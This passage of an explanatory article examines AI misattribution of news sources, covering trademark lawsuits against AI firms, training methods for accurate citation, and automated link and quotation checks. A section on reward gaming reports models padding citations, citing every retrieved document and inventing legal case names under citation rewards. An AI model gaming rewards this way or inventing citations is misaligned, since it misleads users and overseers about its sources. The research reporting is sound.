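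Encyclopædia Britannica (2025) makes the broader complaint that Perplexity omits parts of Britannica's content without disclosing this, and displays the incomplete version beside Britannica's trademarks. Users may then think that Britannica produced or approved it. An answer about the ferry could mislead in this way if it credited the *Courier* with a report that the hull was unsafe but left out managing director Owen Teale's reply that the ferry had passed its inspection. The *Courier* would look unfair even though each remaining sentence was accurate.

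A 1976 case gives this theory some support. A federal appeals court in New York sided with the comedy group Monty Python, which objected that the broadcaster ABC had cut 24 minutes from 90 minutes of its programmes. The court held that showing a badly mutilated version under the group's name probably violated the Lanham Act. One judge thought a clear notice that the group had not approved the cuts would have avoided the problem. AI companies could make a similar argument, because readers expect a summary to be shorter than its source. If every omission were a violation, no summary could safely name its source, so a workable rule would have to cover only omissions that change the meaning.

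Perplexity's motion in the Britannica case targeted a copyright claim about the outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). Britannica also sued Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026) describes a dispute about copying in training, live retrieval and Claude's answers, not about false attribution.

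### The *New York Times* case

The *Times* lawsuit has produced the most detailed argument about trademarks. Perplexity pointed out in its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in February, that The New York Times Company did not own the names Wirecutter, its product review site, or The Athletic, its sports publication. The *Times* responded by adding the two companies that own the names as plaintiffs.

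In a new motion filed in April, Perplexity (2026) says the revised complaint has only two examples of invented content. One output allegedly credited Wirecutter with praising a product it had not praised, and the other allegedly credited The Athletic with made-up content. Perplexity argues that the *Times* itself has no claim, because neither example puts false content under the name *The New York Times*. By contrast, the publishers in the Cohere case gave examples for a dozen publications, and the owners of all those names were claimants.

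The Athletic example is especially relevant to summarizers. Perplexity notes that the complaint refers to "outcomes not listed in the article", which suggests that its product started from a real Athletic article and added results that weren't there. If the court rules on this example, it may have to decide whether linking to a genuine article makes it lawful to use the publisher's name even when the answer misstates the article.

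Perplexity also argues that it doesn't use the publishers' names in its advertising, whereas McMahon understood the allegations to be that Cohere did. This is a real difference, but McMahon also relied on the risk that false answers would divert readers and subscriptions, which could apply to Perplexity. Another argument is that some of the *Times*'s registrations cover goods such as tote bags, umbrellas and babies' clothes. That could weaken infringement claims based on those registrations, but it matters less for false designation of origin, which doesn't require a registration.

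On dilution, Perplexity says that Wirecutter and The Athletic are known only to people interested in product reviews and sports. According to the complaint, Wirecutter has 3.3 million email subscribers and The Athletic has about 12 million subscribers. Perplexity cites Stein's ruling on Ziff Davis, but that ruling depended heavily on how the complaint in that case described each name, and it did not hold that a specialist publication can't be famous.

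Law360's case-tracking page, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), reports that the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* asked the judge in May 2026 to reject Perplexity's motion. They argued that Perplexity can't blame users for the output of a system it built.

### The case for letting AI name its sources

AI companies have a strong argument that they must name publishers to cite them honestly. Perplexity says its answers typically show a small "nytimes" label with a link to the article, which tells readers where the information came from. It lists three conditions for nominative fair use: the name is necessary to identify the source, the company uses no more of the name than necessary, and nothing suggests that the source sponsors or endorses the company. A small label on an accurate summary should meet all three.

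Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports Perplexity's related argument that simply citing the *Times* doesn't suggest an affiliation with it. Newspapers often cite each other, and sometimes get each other's reporting wrong. If the *National Dispatch* wrongly reported that the *Courier* had called the ferry a floating coffin, the *Courier* would ask for a correction, and few people would call the error trademark infringement. It isn't obvious why the rule should be stricter when software makes the same mistake.

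A strict rule could also lead companies to name fewer sources, because each incorrect attribution would risk a lawsuit. Publishers have reason to worry about this, since ChatGPT already seldom credited newsrooms in the McGill audit unless users asked for sources.

Readers may also understand that the AI company wrote the summary, since its logo is usually at the top of the page and the publisher's name appears beside a link. But courts shouldn't assume they do, because many people in the BBC's survey said they would hold the news source partly responsible for an AI system's errors. Trademark law, though, is concerned with whether readers think the publisher wrote or approved the answer, which isn't quite the same as blaming it for a mistake.

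Another argument comes from *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods under the Lanham Act means the company that produced the physical goods, not the author whose ideas or words they contain. Fox had let the copyright expire on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar copied the series, edited it and sold it on video as its own work, without crediting Fox.

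*Dastar* makes it very hard to sue over missing credit. If an AI answer uses the *Courier*'s reporting but credits only the *Dispatch*, which reprinted it, the *Courier* would be claiming credit for words and ideas, and the Supreme Court refused to protect that kind of credit. Its reporter Dana Whitlock would have the same problem if the answer left out her name.

AI companies could try to extend *Dastar* by arguing that the answer is the product, that the AI company is its origin, and that the page correctly identifies the company as the origin. "According to the *Courier*" would then concern only where the ideas in the answer came from. McMahon rejected Cohere's broader argument that trademark law shouldn't apply to "communicative products". She read *Dastar* as limiting claims that a defendant sold someone else's work as its own. The publishers instead complained that Cohere had presented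 its own text as theirs.

Her reading is persuasive when an entire article is invented, because the article looks like the publisher's product, just as a fake handbag looks like Chanel's. It is less persuasive when an otherwise accurate summary with a working link contains one false sentence, because a reader could see the publisher as a source without thinking it wrote the summary. There could be liability between these extremes, for example when an answer invents a long quotation or falsely says that Wirecutter recommends a product. A false recommendation seems particularly serious because Wirecutter is known for its recommendations.

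The federal appeals court that covers New York treats the conditions for nominative fair use as additional factors in assessing confusion, not as a complete defence. A judge would therefore have to look at the whole answer, including how prominent the publisher's name is and how much of the text came from that publisher.

### The Berlin perfume case

LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled for an AI search company on 1 June 2026 in case 52 O 62/26 eV. The judgment does not name the defendant, which runs a search engine from Dublin, but the features it describes match Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for "Duftzwillinge", or scent twins, of a branded perfume, the AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to sellers. The claimant, which sells branded perfumes, sought an interim injunction to stop the search engine from using its trademarks in these lists.

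Under EU law, a company infringes a trademark only if it actively uses the name, controls that use and uses the name in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court said the search engine's operator did none of this. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect the search engine to write its own content. The court considered this clear enough from the links, page extracts and preview images that no disclaimer was needed. It also said that the content depended on what other people had published and that the operator did not steer it.

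Advertisements for the imitations sometimes appeared above the summaries, but this didn't change the result. The EU's highest court had held in 2010 that Google does not itself use a trademark merely by letting advertisers buy it as a keyword. The Berlin court also rejected the unfair competition claim, because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete. The search engine received no payment for the links in the summaries, and any boost to the imitators' sales was a side effect.

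The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Berlin decision with the Munich judgment from four days earlier, which treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. Grünecker thinks the Berlin view arguably reflects more closely how AI search works, and warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation. The two courts applied different laws, so both results could stand, but they disagreed about how users see an AI summary.

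The claimant in the Berlin case objected to any mention of its trademarks in lists that summarized comparisons from other websites, whatever the source, so the case was not about false attribution. If an AI summary invents a quotation and attributes it to a newspaper, the court's point about other people's content does not apply, because nobody else published the quotation. A search company could still argue that it was not using the newspaper's name to promote its own business. The court did not decide what a search company must do after someone reports an infringement, because the claimant said its case did not depend on that.

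### Watermarks and false bylines in Britain

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the English High Court reached a different conclusion about who controls what a model produces. It considered images from Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, some of which carried distorted copies of the watermarks that Getty and its iStock service put on their photographs. The model had learned to produce these marks from watermarked pictures in its training data. A watermark identifies a picture's supplier, so a generated one is a kind of false attribution.

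The judge found that some watermarked pictures from early versions of the model infringed Getty's trademarks, and rejected the argument that only the users were responsible. British trademark law comes from the same European rules that the Berlin court applied, so her ruling suggests that a company can be responsible for a name its model adds. But she called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope" and rejected the claim that the watermarks had harmed the reputation of Getty's trademarks. Like the articles in the Cohere case, the pictures were new works with someone else's name on them rather than summaries of existing works.

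British law also gives individuals a remedy that doesn't depend on owning a trademark. Under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people have the right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. They don't need to show that the work is defamatory or that they lost money. An older version of this right helped the singer Dorothy Squires, who sued the *News of the World* over an article written as if in her own words. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark won a case under the 1988 Act over a newspaper's parody of his diaries, because readers could think he had written it.

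Whitlock could use this right if a chatbot invented a whole article and put her byline on it. It would be less useful to Ruth Amsel, the engineer, if a summarizer credited her with one short invented sentence, which may not count as a literary work. A false reference to a book that doesn't exist, like the one in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, would probably fall outside the British right because there is no work to attribute. The right applies mainly when someone issues copies to the public or shows the work in public, and it is unclear whether a private answer to one user qualifies. American law has a similar right only for certain works of visual art, so a US journalist given a false byline would have to rely on defamation, trademark or state law.

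## Can models be trained to attribute accurately?

Training clearly makes the pages a model cites more likely to support its sentences. It is much less clear that training teaches a model to cite the pages it actually used. No published method seems to reward a summarizer for naming the right speaker or original publisher when it restates web pages.

Most of the methods combine two kinds of training. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the researchers wanted.

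### Human ratings of quoted evidence

GopherCite, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter system, was an early attempt to train a model to attribute accurately. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how it fetched pages through Google Search and wrote an answer, followed by a page title and a quotation. Software restricted the quotation to exact text from the page, so GopherCite could not invent one.

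Human raters compared pairs of answers. They marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and then chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices from 33,242 rated pairs. The researchers used this reward model in reinforcement learning, and also to pick the best of many answers to the same question. The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

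| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 75% | 67% |

Picking from many answers helped more than reinforcement learning. The test had only about 120 questions of each type, so differences of a few points could be chance. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the best scores rose to 90% and 80%.

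Training did not make the answers more truthful on questions designed to provoke false answers, because a page can support a false claim. Menick and colleagues also did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the claim. The reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, which matters for third parties because the model couldn't detect when a quotation from the *Courier* left out Owen Teale's reply.

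### Imitating sentence-level citations

*LongCite* (2024) replaced the human raters with AI models. An automated pipeline wrote questions and answers about long documents, found relevant passages for each statement in the answers, and picked out the sentences that supported it. *LongCite* used the resulting set of about 45,000 examples to train two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.0 out of 100 on a benchmark that combines citation precision and recall. The ordinary chat version of the same model scored 19.7, and GPT-4o scored 65.6. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the citation format, since the untrained models had seen only one example of it. A model trained this way also learns any citation mistakes its teachers made.

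### A reward for every citation

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that scores each part of an answer separately. A model gained 0.2 points for each expected fact it included, each sentence its citations fully supported and each citation that helped, and lost 0.2 points for each failure. Suppose an answer about the ferry includes two of three expected facts, supports two of its three sentences, and has two useful citations out of three. Each category gains 0.4 points and loses 0.2, so the total is 0.6.

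In reinforcement learning, each score was attached to the sentence or citation it concerned, which showed the model where it had gone wrong. The researchers also used the scores to choose good answers for the model to imitate. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, and about 3,000 training questions. The table gives citation recall and precision on two of the three test sets:

| Model | Ambiguous factual questions | "How" and "why" questions |
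|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B with two examples | 14% / 15% | 14% / 9% |
| After imitating ChatGPT's answers | 75% / 68% | 50% / 46% |
| After training with separate rewards | 78% / 76% | 61% / 60% |
| ChatGPT itself, early 2023 version | 75% / 71% | 51% / 48% |

Most of the small model's improvement came from imitating its teacher, but adding rewards made it outperform the teacher. The rewards barely helped on a third test set, where the answers were lists. Giving each answer one overall score worked less well than using separate rewards, and reached only 51% precision on the "how" and "why" questions.

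The researchers also examined citation errors in 30 answers by hand. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors: 12 misreadings of a cited passage, six irrelevant citations, and one case where the model took content from one passage and cited another. The reward should discourage that last mistake unless the wrong passage also contains the claim.

### SelfCite: scoring a citation by removing it

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) scores citations without human raters or a judging model. A good citation should be both necessary and sufficient, so the method measures how much less likely the model is to write a sentence when the cited text is removed, and how likely the sentence remains when only the cited text is left.

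Let $r$ be the sentence, $C$ the whole source text, $E$ the cited part and $C \setminus E$ everything else. The first score is the drop in probability when the cited part disappears, and the second shows how well the probability holds up when only that part remains:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is their sum. The term for the whole text cancels out:

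$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose a model has written "The regulator fined Brannock Lines in June" from the *Courier* story and can cite either the line about the fine or Ruth Amsel's quotation about the hull. These invented probabilities are far higher than real ones would be, but only their ratios matter:

| Cited text | Probability with the whole story | Without the cited text | With only the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
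|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line about the fine | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.30 | −0.22 | 2.08 |
| Amsel's quotation | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −3.00 | −2.89 |

The line about the fine scores far higher, but real differences can be much smaller. In one example from the paper, a summary of a government report on privacy needed three sentences as support. The model's usual citation, which missed one of them and included an irrelevant one, scored 0.547, against 0.578 for the correct citation.

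Chuang and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter *LongCite* model suggest ten citations for each sentence and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised its score on the *LongCite* benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5. (The starting score differs from the 72.0 above because they ran the test again.) They then trained the model on about 2,000 questions to prefer the better citations, which gave a score of 77.9 without the extra sampling. Combining the two methods gave 79.1. The answers remained about as accurate as before.

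The method comes closer than most to rewarding faithfulness because it tests whether the cited text affects what the model writes. But if the model can produce a fact without the source, removing the source may hardly change the probability of the model's statement, and even a good citation will get little reward. The same happens if the input contains both the *Courier* story and the *National Dispatch* reprint. Removing either leaves the other, so the reward doesn't distinguish the original from the reprint.

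The method also doesn't correct a wrong speaker. Suppose the model writes "Owen Teale admitted that the hull was unsafe in March" and cites Amsel's quotation. Because the name is wrong, the sentence might have a probability of only 0.01 given the whole story, but that term cancels out of the reward. If the probability is 0.0001 without the quotation and 0.008 with the quotation alone, the reward is log 80, or 4.38. The method compares citations for a sentence that already exists, so it would attach the most relevant passage even to a misattributed admission.

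### Rewards for research agents

Research agents need rewards that cover searching and report writing as well as citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B, another small open model, on about 9,000 research tasks. An automated pipeline broke a topic into smaller questions, found documents that answered them, and used those documents to write the task and its marking criteria. Half of the agent's reward came from meeting the criteria, 20% from citations, 20% from following the required format and 10% from searching enough.

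To calculate the citation reward, a judging model checks every claim in the report. A cited claim gets 1 point for recall if the source fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It gets 1 point for precision if the source is relevant and 0 if it isn't. An uncited claim loses its recall point only if the judge thinks it needed a source. The two scores combine into one for each claim:

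$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \text{precision}}$$

A claim with partial support from a relevant page therefore scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The average over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends mainly on whether the citations point to pages the agent retrieved and are attached to meaningful text. It also includes small bonuses for citing up to six different sources and spreading them through the report.

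Zhu and colleagues first trained the model on 200 example reports and research steps from GPT-5.1, then used reinforcement learning. These are the results on 100 questions about scientific literature:

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, no further training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After 200 examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
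| OpenAI's research agent | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed pipeline using Claude Sonnet | 92.4% | 81.2% |

On this test, a small trained model cited better than a much more capable commercial agent, but Ai2 ScholarQA did better than both by using a fixed sequence of steps around an existing model. This fits the gains Hirsch and colleagues got without training, by changing a research agent's notes or prompt.

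Other recent methods try to reward the right parts of a long search. *STAMP* (2026) checks which cited documents support the answer, then gives extra credit to the search steps that first found them. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses questions that refer to people or things without naming them. The agent earns points for identifying each one, citing a page that supports each fact, and connecting the facts to the answer.

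### How models game citation rewards

The simplest way to exploit a citation reward is to cite more. When Chuang and colleagues trained their model without correcting for length, its average citation across the benchmark grew from 84 tokens to 153, and precision on one of the benchmark's five sets of questions fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. The higher-scoring citations in the training data were slightly longer, and the model learned to imitate their length. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations so that length no longer predicted which citation was better. Precision on the same set of questions then rose to 82.3%.

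Even with that fix, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lowered precision to 75.3% and lengthened the average citation to 195 tokens. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a similar strategy, "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it found to make sure it includes the right ones. The paper's reward deducts points for irrelevant citations.

Rewards that only check for the presence of citations are riskier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with a reward that encouraged citations. After training, the number of strings that looked like citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. One case name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembled the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The software that collected the names shortened some of them, so some may refer to real cases. All 12 case names it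 found passed a check of their format, but passing such a check is weak evidence that a case exists.

Ordinary chatbot training may create a similar incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared raw language models with versions trained to follow instructions and satisfy users. The share of citations that were invented was 4.8% in the raw models and 56.7% in the trained versions. Asking for citations sharply increased invented citations in the trained versions but reduced them in the three raw models of the original sample. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations rated the trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

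Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since a model that invents a source when asked for one may just be following instructions. A prediction that invented sources would increase most where the incentive to invent them was strongest also failed. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

### Fewer or easier claims

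A model could also raise its score by writing less, and Huang and colleagues' results offer some evidence of this. On questions from a dataset that the model had not trained on, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66%, while the number of sentences fell from 7,293 to 6,256. But dropping weak sentences can't explain the whole gain, because the percentages imply that the number of supported sentences rose from about 3,740 to 4,140.

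Leaving out the reward for correct content did more damage. With only the citation rewards, the model found 12.6% of the expected answers on the list questions, down from 17.5%, and its citations got no better. Citation recall on the "how" and "why" questions improved slightly, from 61.3% to 62.9%, but the answers covered fewer of the expected points. Training seems to need a reward for useful content as well as one for citations.

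An agent can raise its *DEEPRUBRIC* reward by adding transitions and summaries that need no source, because these get full marks and count as much as factual claims. If an agent supports three of five factual claims and the other two score zero, its average is 0.6. Adding five sentences that need no source would raise the average to 0.8 without improving the sourcing. This would add only 0.024 to a total reward that can reach 1, and the paper doesn't report that the agent padded its answers this way. Counting only claims that need a source would prevent this.

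### Do the gains survive a new judge and the live web?

A model trained against an automatic judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This problem most affects the work of Huang and colleagues, who trained with the same automatic checks that produced their main results. Two of the newer methods avoided it by using different scoring in training and testing. Chuang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities as the reward and tested the model with GPT-4o as the judge. Zhu and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested citations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still improved, so they had learned more than how to exploit one judge's errors, although different judges may share some errors.

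Human raters would provide a better check. Zhu and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of reports from their agent and DR Tulu, an earlier agent trained with a similar citation reward. On citation quality, their agent won 11 comparisons, tied 12 and lost 7. This doesn't show how much reinforcement learning helped, because both agents were trained with it. Comparing the same agent before and after that training would be more informative.

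The gains carried over to live search. The *DEEPRUBRIC* agent trained on stored copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers, but the test used Google Search, Google Scholar and live web pages. Its higher precision and recall are fairly good evidence that it learned a general skill. However, the questions were still about scientific literature, where pages usually identify their authors clearly. A news story that quotes several people and has been reprinted by other outlets would be a harder test.

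More training doesn't always improve citations. DR Tulu's average score across three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 68.2 between its 1,000th and 1,900th training steps, but its citation precision fell from 90.6% to 88.6% and its citation recall from 76.1% to 73.7%. These drops could be due to chance, but they are consistent with citations making up only part of the training reward.

### Citing the page the model used

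Rewarding only correct answers doesn't seem to teach models to cite faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan planted a few words of an answer in an unrelated passage to see whether the citation would move. Their tests included three search agents built from the same Qwen model and trained to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. One, R-Search, did worse on all four sets of questions, but the difference was clear on only one set, where it followed the planted words 3 percentage points more often.

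The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training. The result is unsurprising, because training did not penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer was right.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test as a penalty during training. The software would copy a few words of the model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, run the question again and deduct points if the citation moved. This would take little compute and need no judge, but they haven't tried it. A model might learn to discount text at the ends of passages, because their test always put the copied words there. The penalty could also lower a model's score for following an instruction to cite text that contains its answer.

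*Proof-of-Use* (2025) alters the evidence during training and rewards an agent according to how it responds to the change. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead prompt the model for what it remembers at each search and show this beside the search results. The agent must then say which of the two its answer relies on, and it earns points if the answer matches that source.

The 3-billion-parameter agent fabricated evidence in about 4% of its answers, compared with 16% for an earlier agent. This is promising, but the reward doesn't prove that the agent used the source it named. If its memory and the search results both contain the answer, the agent can name either one and pass. The judge for fabrication checked whether the reasoning relied on the information provided to the agent. If that information included the model's own recollections, part of the drop may come from relabelling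 memory as evidence.

### Rewards for naming the right source

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding a model for giving credit. The researchers hid a citation in a scientific paper, asked a model to search for the missing source, and gave it 1 point for finding the paper that the original author had cited and 0 for any other, even a similar paper that supported the same statement.

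After training on 350 examples, a model with 4 billion parameters found the right paper 59.8% of the time, up from 49.4%. The test used 299 passages from papers published in 2025, and none of the correct papers had appeared in the training data. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, scored 72.0%.

Choi and colleagues show that a reward can distinguish the intended source from one that is merely relevant, although an author's citation is an imperfect guide to credit because authors sometimes cite a later paper instead of the one that introduced an idea. Something similar might work for news if researchers collected reprints whose original publisher they knew. A summarizer would then be rewarded for crediting the *Courier* but not the *Dispatch*.

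Researchers have also rewarded models for naming the right speaker, but not in summaries of web pages. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) trains a model to transcribe recordings and rewards it for matching words to speakers, counting the speakers correctly and keeping them in order. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) trains a model for group chats, using a reward that compares each item in the model's memory with a reference that records what was said, whom it concerns and where it came from. Both methods need correctly labeled training data, which someone would have to create for news stories.

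*Chaining the Evidence* comes closest to penalizing conflation. An agent that misidentifies a person in one of the paper's questions loses the points for facts about that person. But the questions are artificial and have known answers. The reward doesn't test whether an ordinary report about Brannock Lines also includes facts about Brannock Freight.

The rewards for support indirectly penalize some of these errors, but a lenient judge can miss them. *DEEPRUBRIC* tells its judge to rate a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source. If a summary says "Owen Teale told the *Courier* that the hull was unsafe in March, three months before the regulator fined the company," and only the speaker is wrong, the judge could give it full marks. An easy improvement would be to rate any statement with a wrong name as unsupported.

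The agent's marking criteria may catch some wrong names. Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts, such as names, dates and negations, in each of 750 reports and scored both versions. The original scored higher about 94% of the time. Zhu and colleagues don't give a separate result for names, and a single wrong speaker would be harder to detect than several errors.

### What developers ask of their models

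OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has listed honesty and transparency among its five main values since October 2026. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under this constitution, Claude should assert only what it believes to be true, express the right amount of uncertainty and never try to create a false impression.

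These principles plainly rule out knowingly inventing a quotation. They apply less clearly when a model confuses two companies, since a mistake isn't an attempt to deceive. The request to express uncertainty is more useful here. A model with low confidence about whether Teale or Amsel was speaking could flag the uncertainty or omit the name.

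## Can attributions be checked automatically?

Software is good at finding dead links and quotations that don't appear on the cited page, but it makes many more mistakes when judging whether the page supports a claim. Researchers have hardly tested whether it can detect when a summary names the wrong speaker or company, and they don't seem to have tested whether it can identify the first publisher of a news story.

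Each error about the ferry calls for a different check:

| What the summarizer writes | Easiest check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| A link to a *Courier* article that doesn't exist | Does the link work? |
| The *Courier* called the ferry "a floating coffin" | Do the quoted words appear on the page? |
| Three passengers were hurt, with a link to the *Courier* story | Does the page support the claim? |
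| Owen Teale admitted that "the hull was unsafe in March" | Does the page credit these words to Teale? |
| The regulator fined Brannock Freight | Is the page about Brannock Freight? |
| The *National Dispatch* revealed that a ferry was unsafe | Did the *Dispatch* publish the story first? |

### Dead and invented links

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published the largest of the link checks described here. Their software requests each page and counts an error or a missing reply as a dead link, except for error 403, which websites often send to block automated visitors. It then looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is "stale". If not, the researchers count the link as invented.

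They first checked answers from ten systems to the research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*:

| System | Links | Dead | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
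| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search systems. The gap comes mainly from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight search systems did.

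A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index. The four OpenAI search models had no stale links, which may mean that they wrote some addresses without retrieving the pages. This evidence is weak because each model had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

A second test covered 168,021 links that newer models gave when answering questions by experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also varied by subject, with Claude's rate at 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

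Rao and colleagues count a link to a real page as invented if the archive never copied the page. This raises their rates of invented links, so it isn't quite right to describe the rates as lower bounds, as they do.

They also gave three models a link checker as a tool and let them correct their own answers to 435 of the expert questions. The share of dead links fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After |
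|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, ended with 7.5% dead links in preliminary experiments. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction.

The real rates after correction are probably a little higher, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links that the three main models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from the earlier answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, another 1% to 2% of the links were dead.

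A link check takes few resources and works well, so there is little reason for a summarizer to skip it. The error it most often misses is a working link to the wrong page. When the check finds a dead link, the model may simply substitute another page on the same topic, and the corrected rates don't show whether the new pages supported the claims.

### Quoted words on the page

Software can check a quotation by searching the cited page for the words inside the quotation marks, ignoring harmless differences such as extra spaces or curly instead of straight quotation marks. An exact match proves that the words are on the page. This check, run against the right sources, would have caught the quotations falsely attributed to Scott Shambaugh and to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book.

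Exact matching also rejects honest quotations that a writer has shortened, translated or adjusted with brackets. Approximate matching allows for small differences. A common method counts the fewest single-character changes that turn one text into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Here is how Ruth Amsel's statement, which is 28 characters long, compares with three versions of it:

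| Version in the answer | Changes | Similarity | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hull was unsafe in March" | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| "The hull was safe in March" | 2 | 93% | No, it reverses the meaning |
| "[It] was unsafe in March" | 8 | 71% | Yes |

A checker that accepts anything above 90% would pass the false version and reject the faithful one with brackets. A better rule is to split the quotation at brackets and ellipses and require each remaining piece to match the source exactly, with the pieces appearing there close together and in the same order.

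Even an exact text match does not show who said the words. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example. Asked for a news article about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted Elon Musk as saying, "Our goal is to advance digital intelligence". The words come from OpenAI's founding statement, not from Musk. Software found the matching text, but a person had to check who had said it.

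No published study seems to give an error rate for quotation checks on AI summaries. When the checker has the full text of the right page, exact matching should almost never accept an invented quotation. It is more likely to reject a genuine quotation or accept one with the wrong name attached.

### Claims and the pages behind them

It is harder to check whether a page supports a claim, because the two can use completely different words. Many early entailment checks used small models trained on sentence pairs labelled by people. Newer ones often use a general chat model with written instructions for assessing support.

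*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven collections of claims that people had already checked against evidence. Half of the test claims were supported. A version of GPT-3.5 trained to check such claims scored only about 80% on macro-F1, the average of its scores for supported and unsupported claims. More powerful models weren't always better. On the three collections kept out of training, GPT-4 averaged 79%, slightly below an older entailment model with 11 billion parameters.

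GPT-4 did worst on claims from ExpertQA, a collection of specialist questions. When it gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims. Li and colleagues also examined over 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In about two thirds, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 27% arose because the model had seen only an extract of the web page that the human raters had seen in full. These models are now old, but a checker that sees only part of a page will still make mistakes of this second kind.

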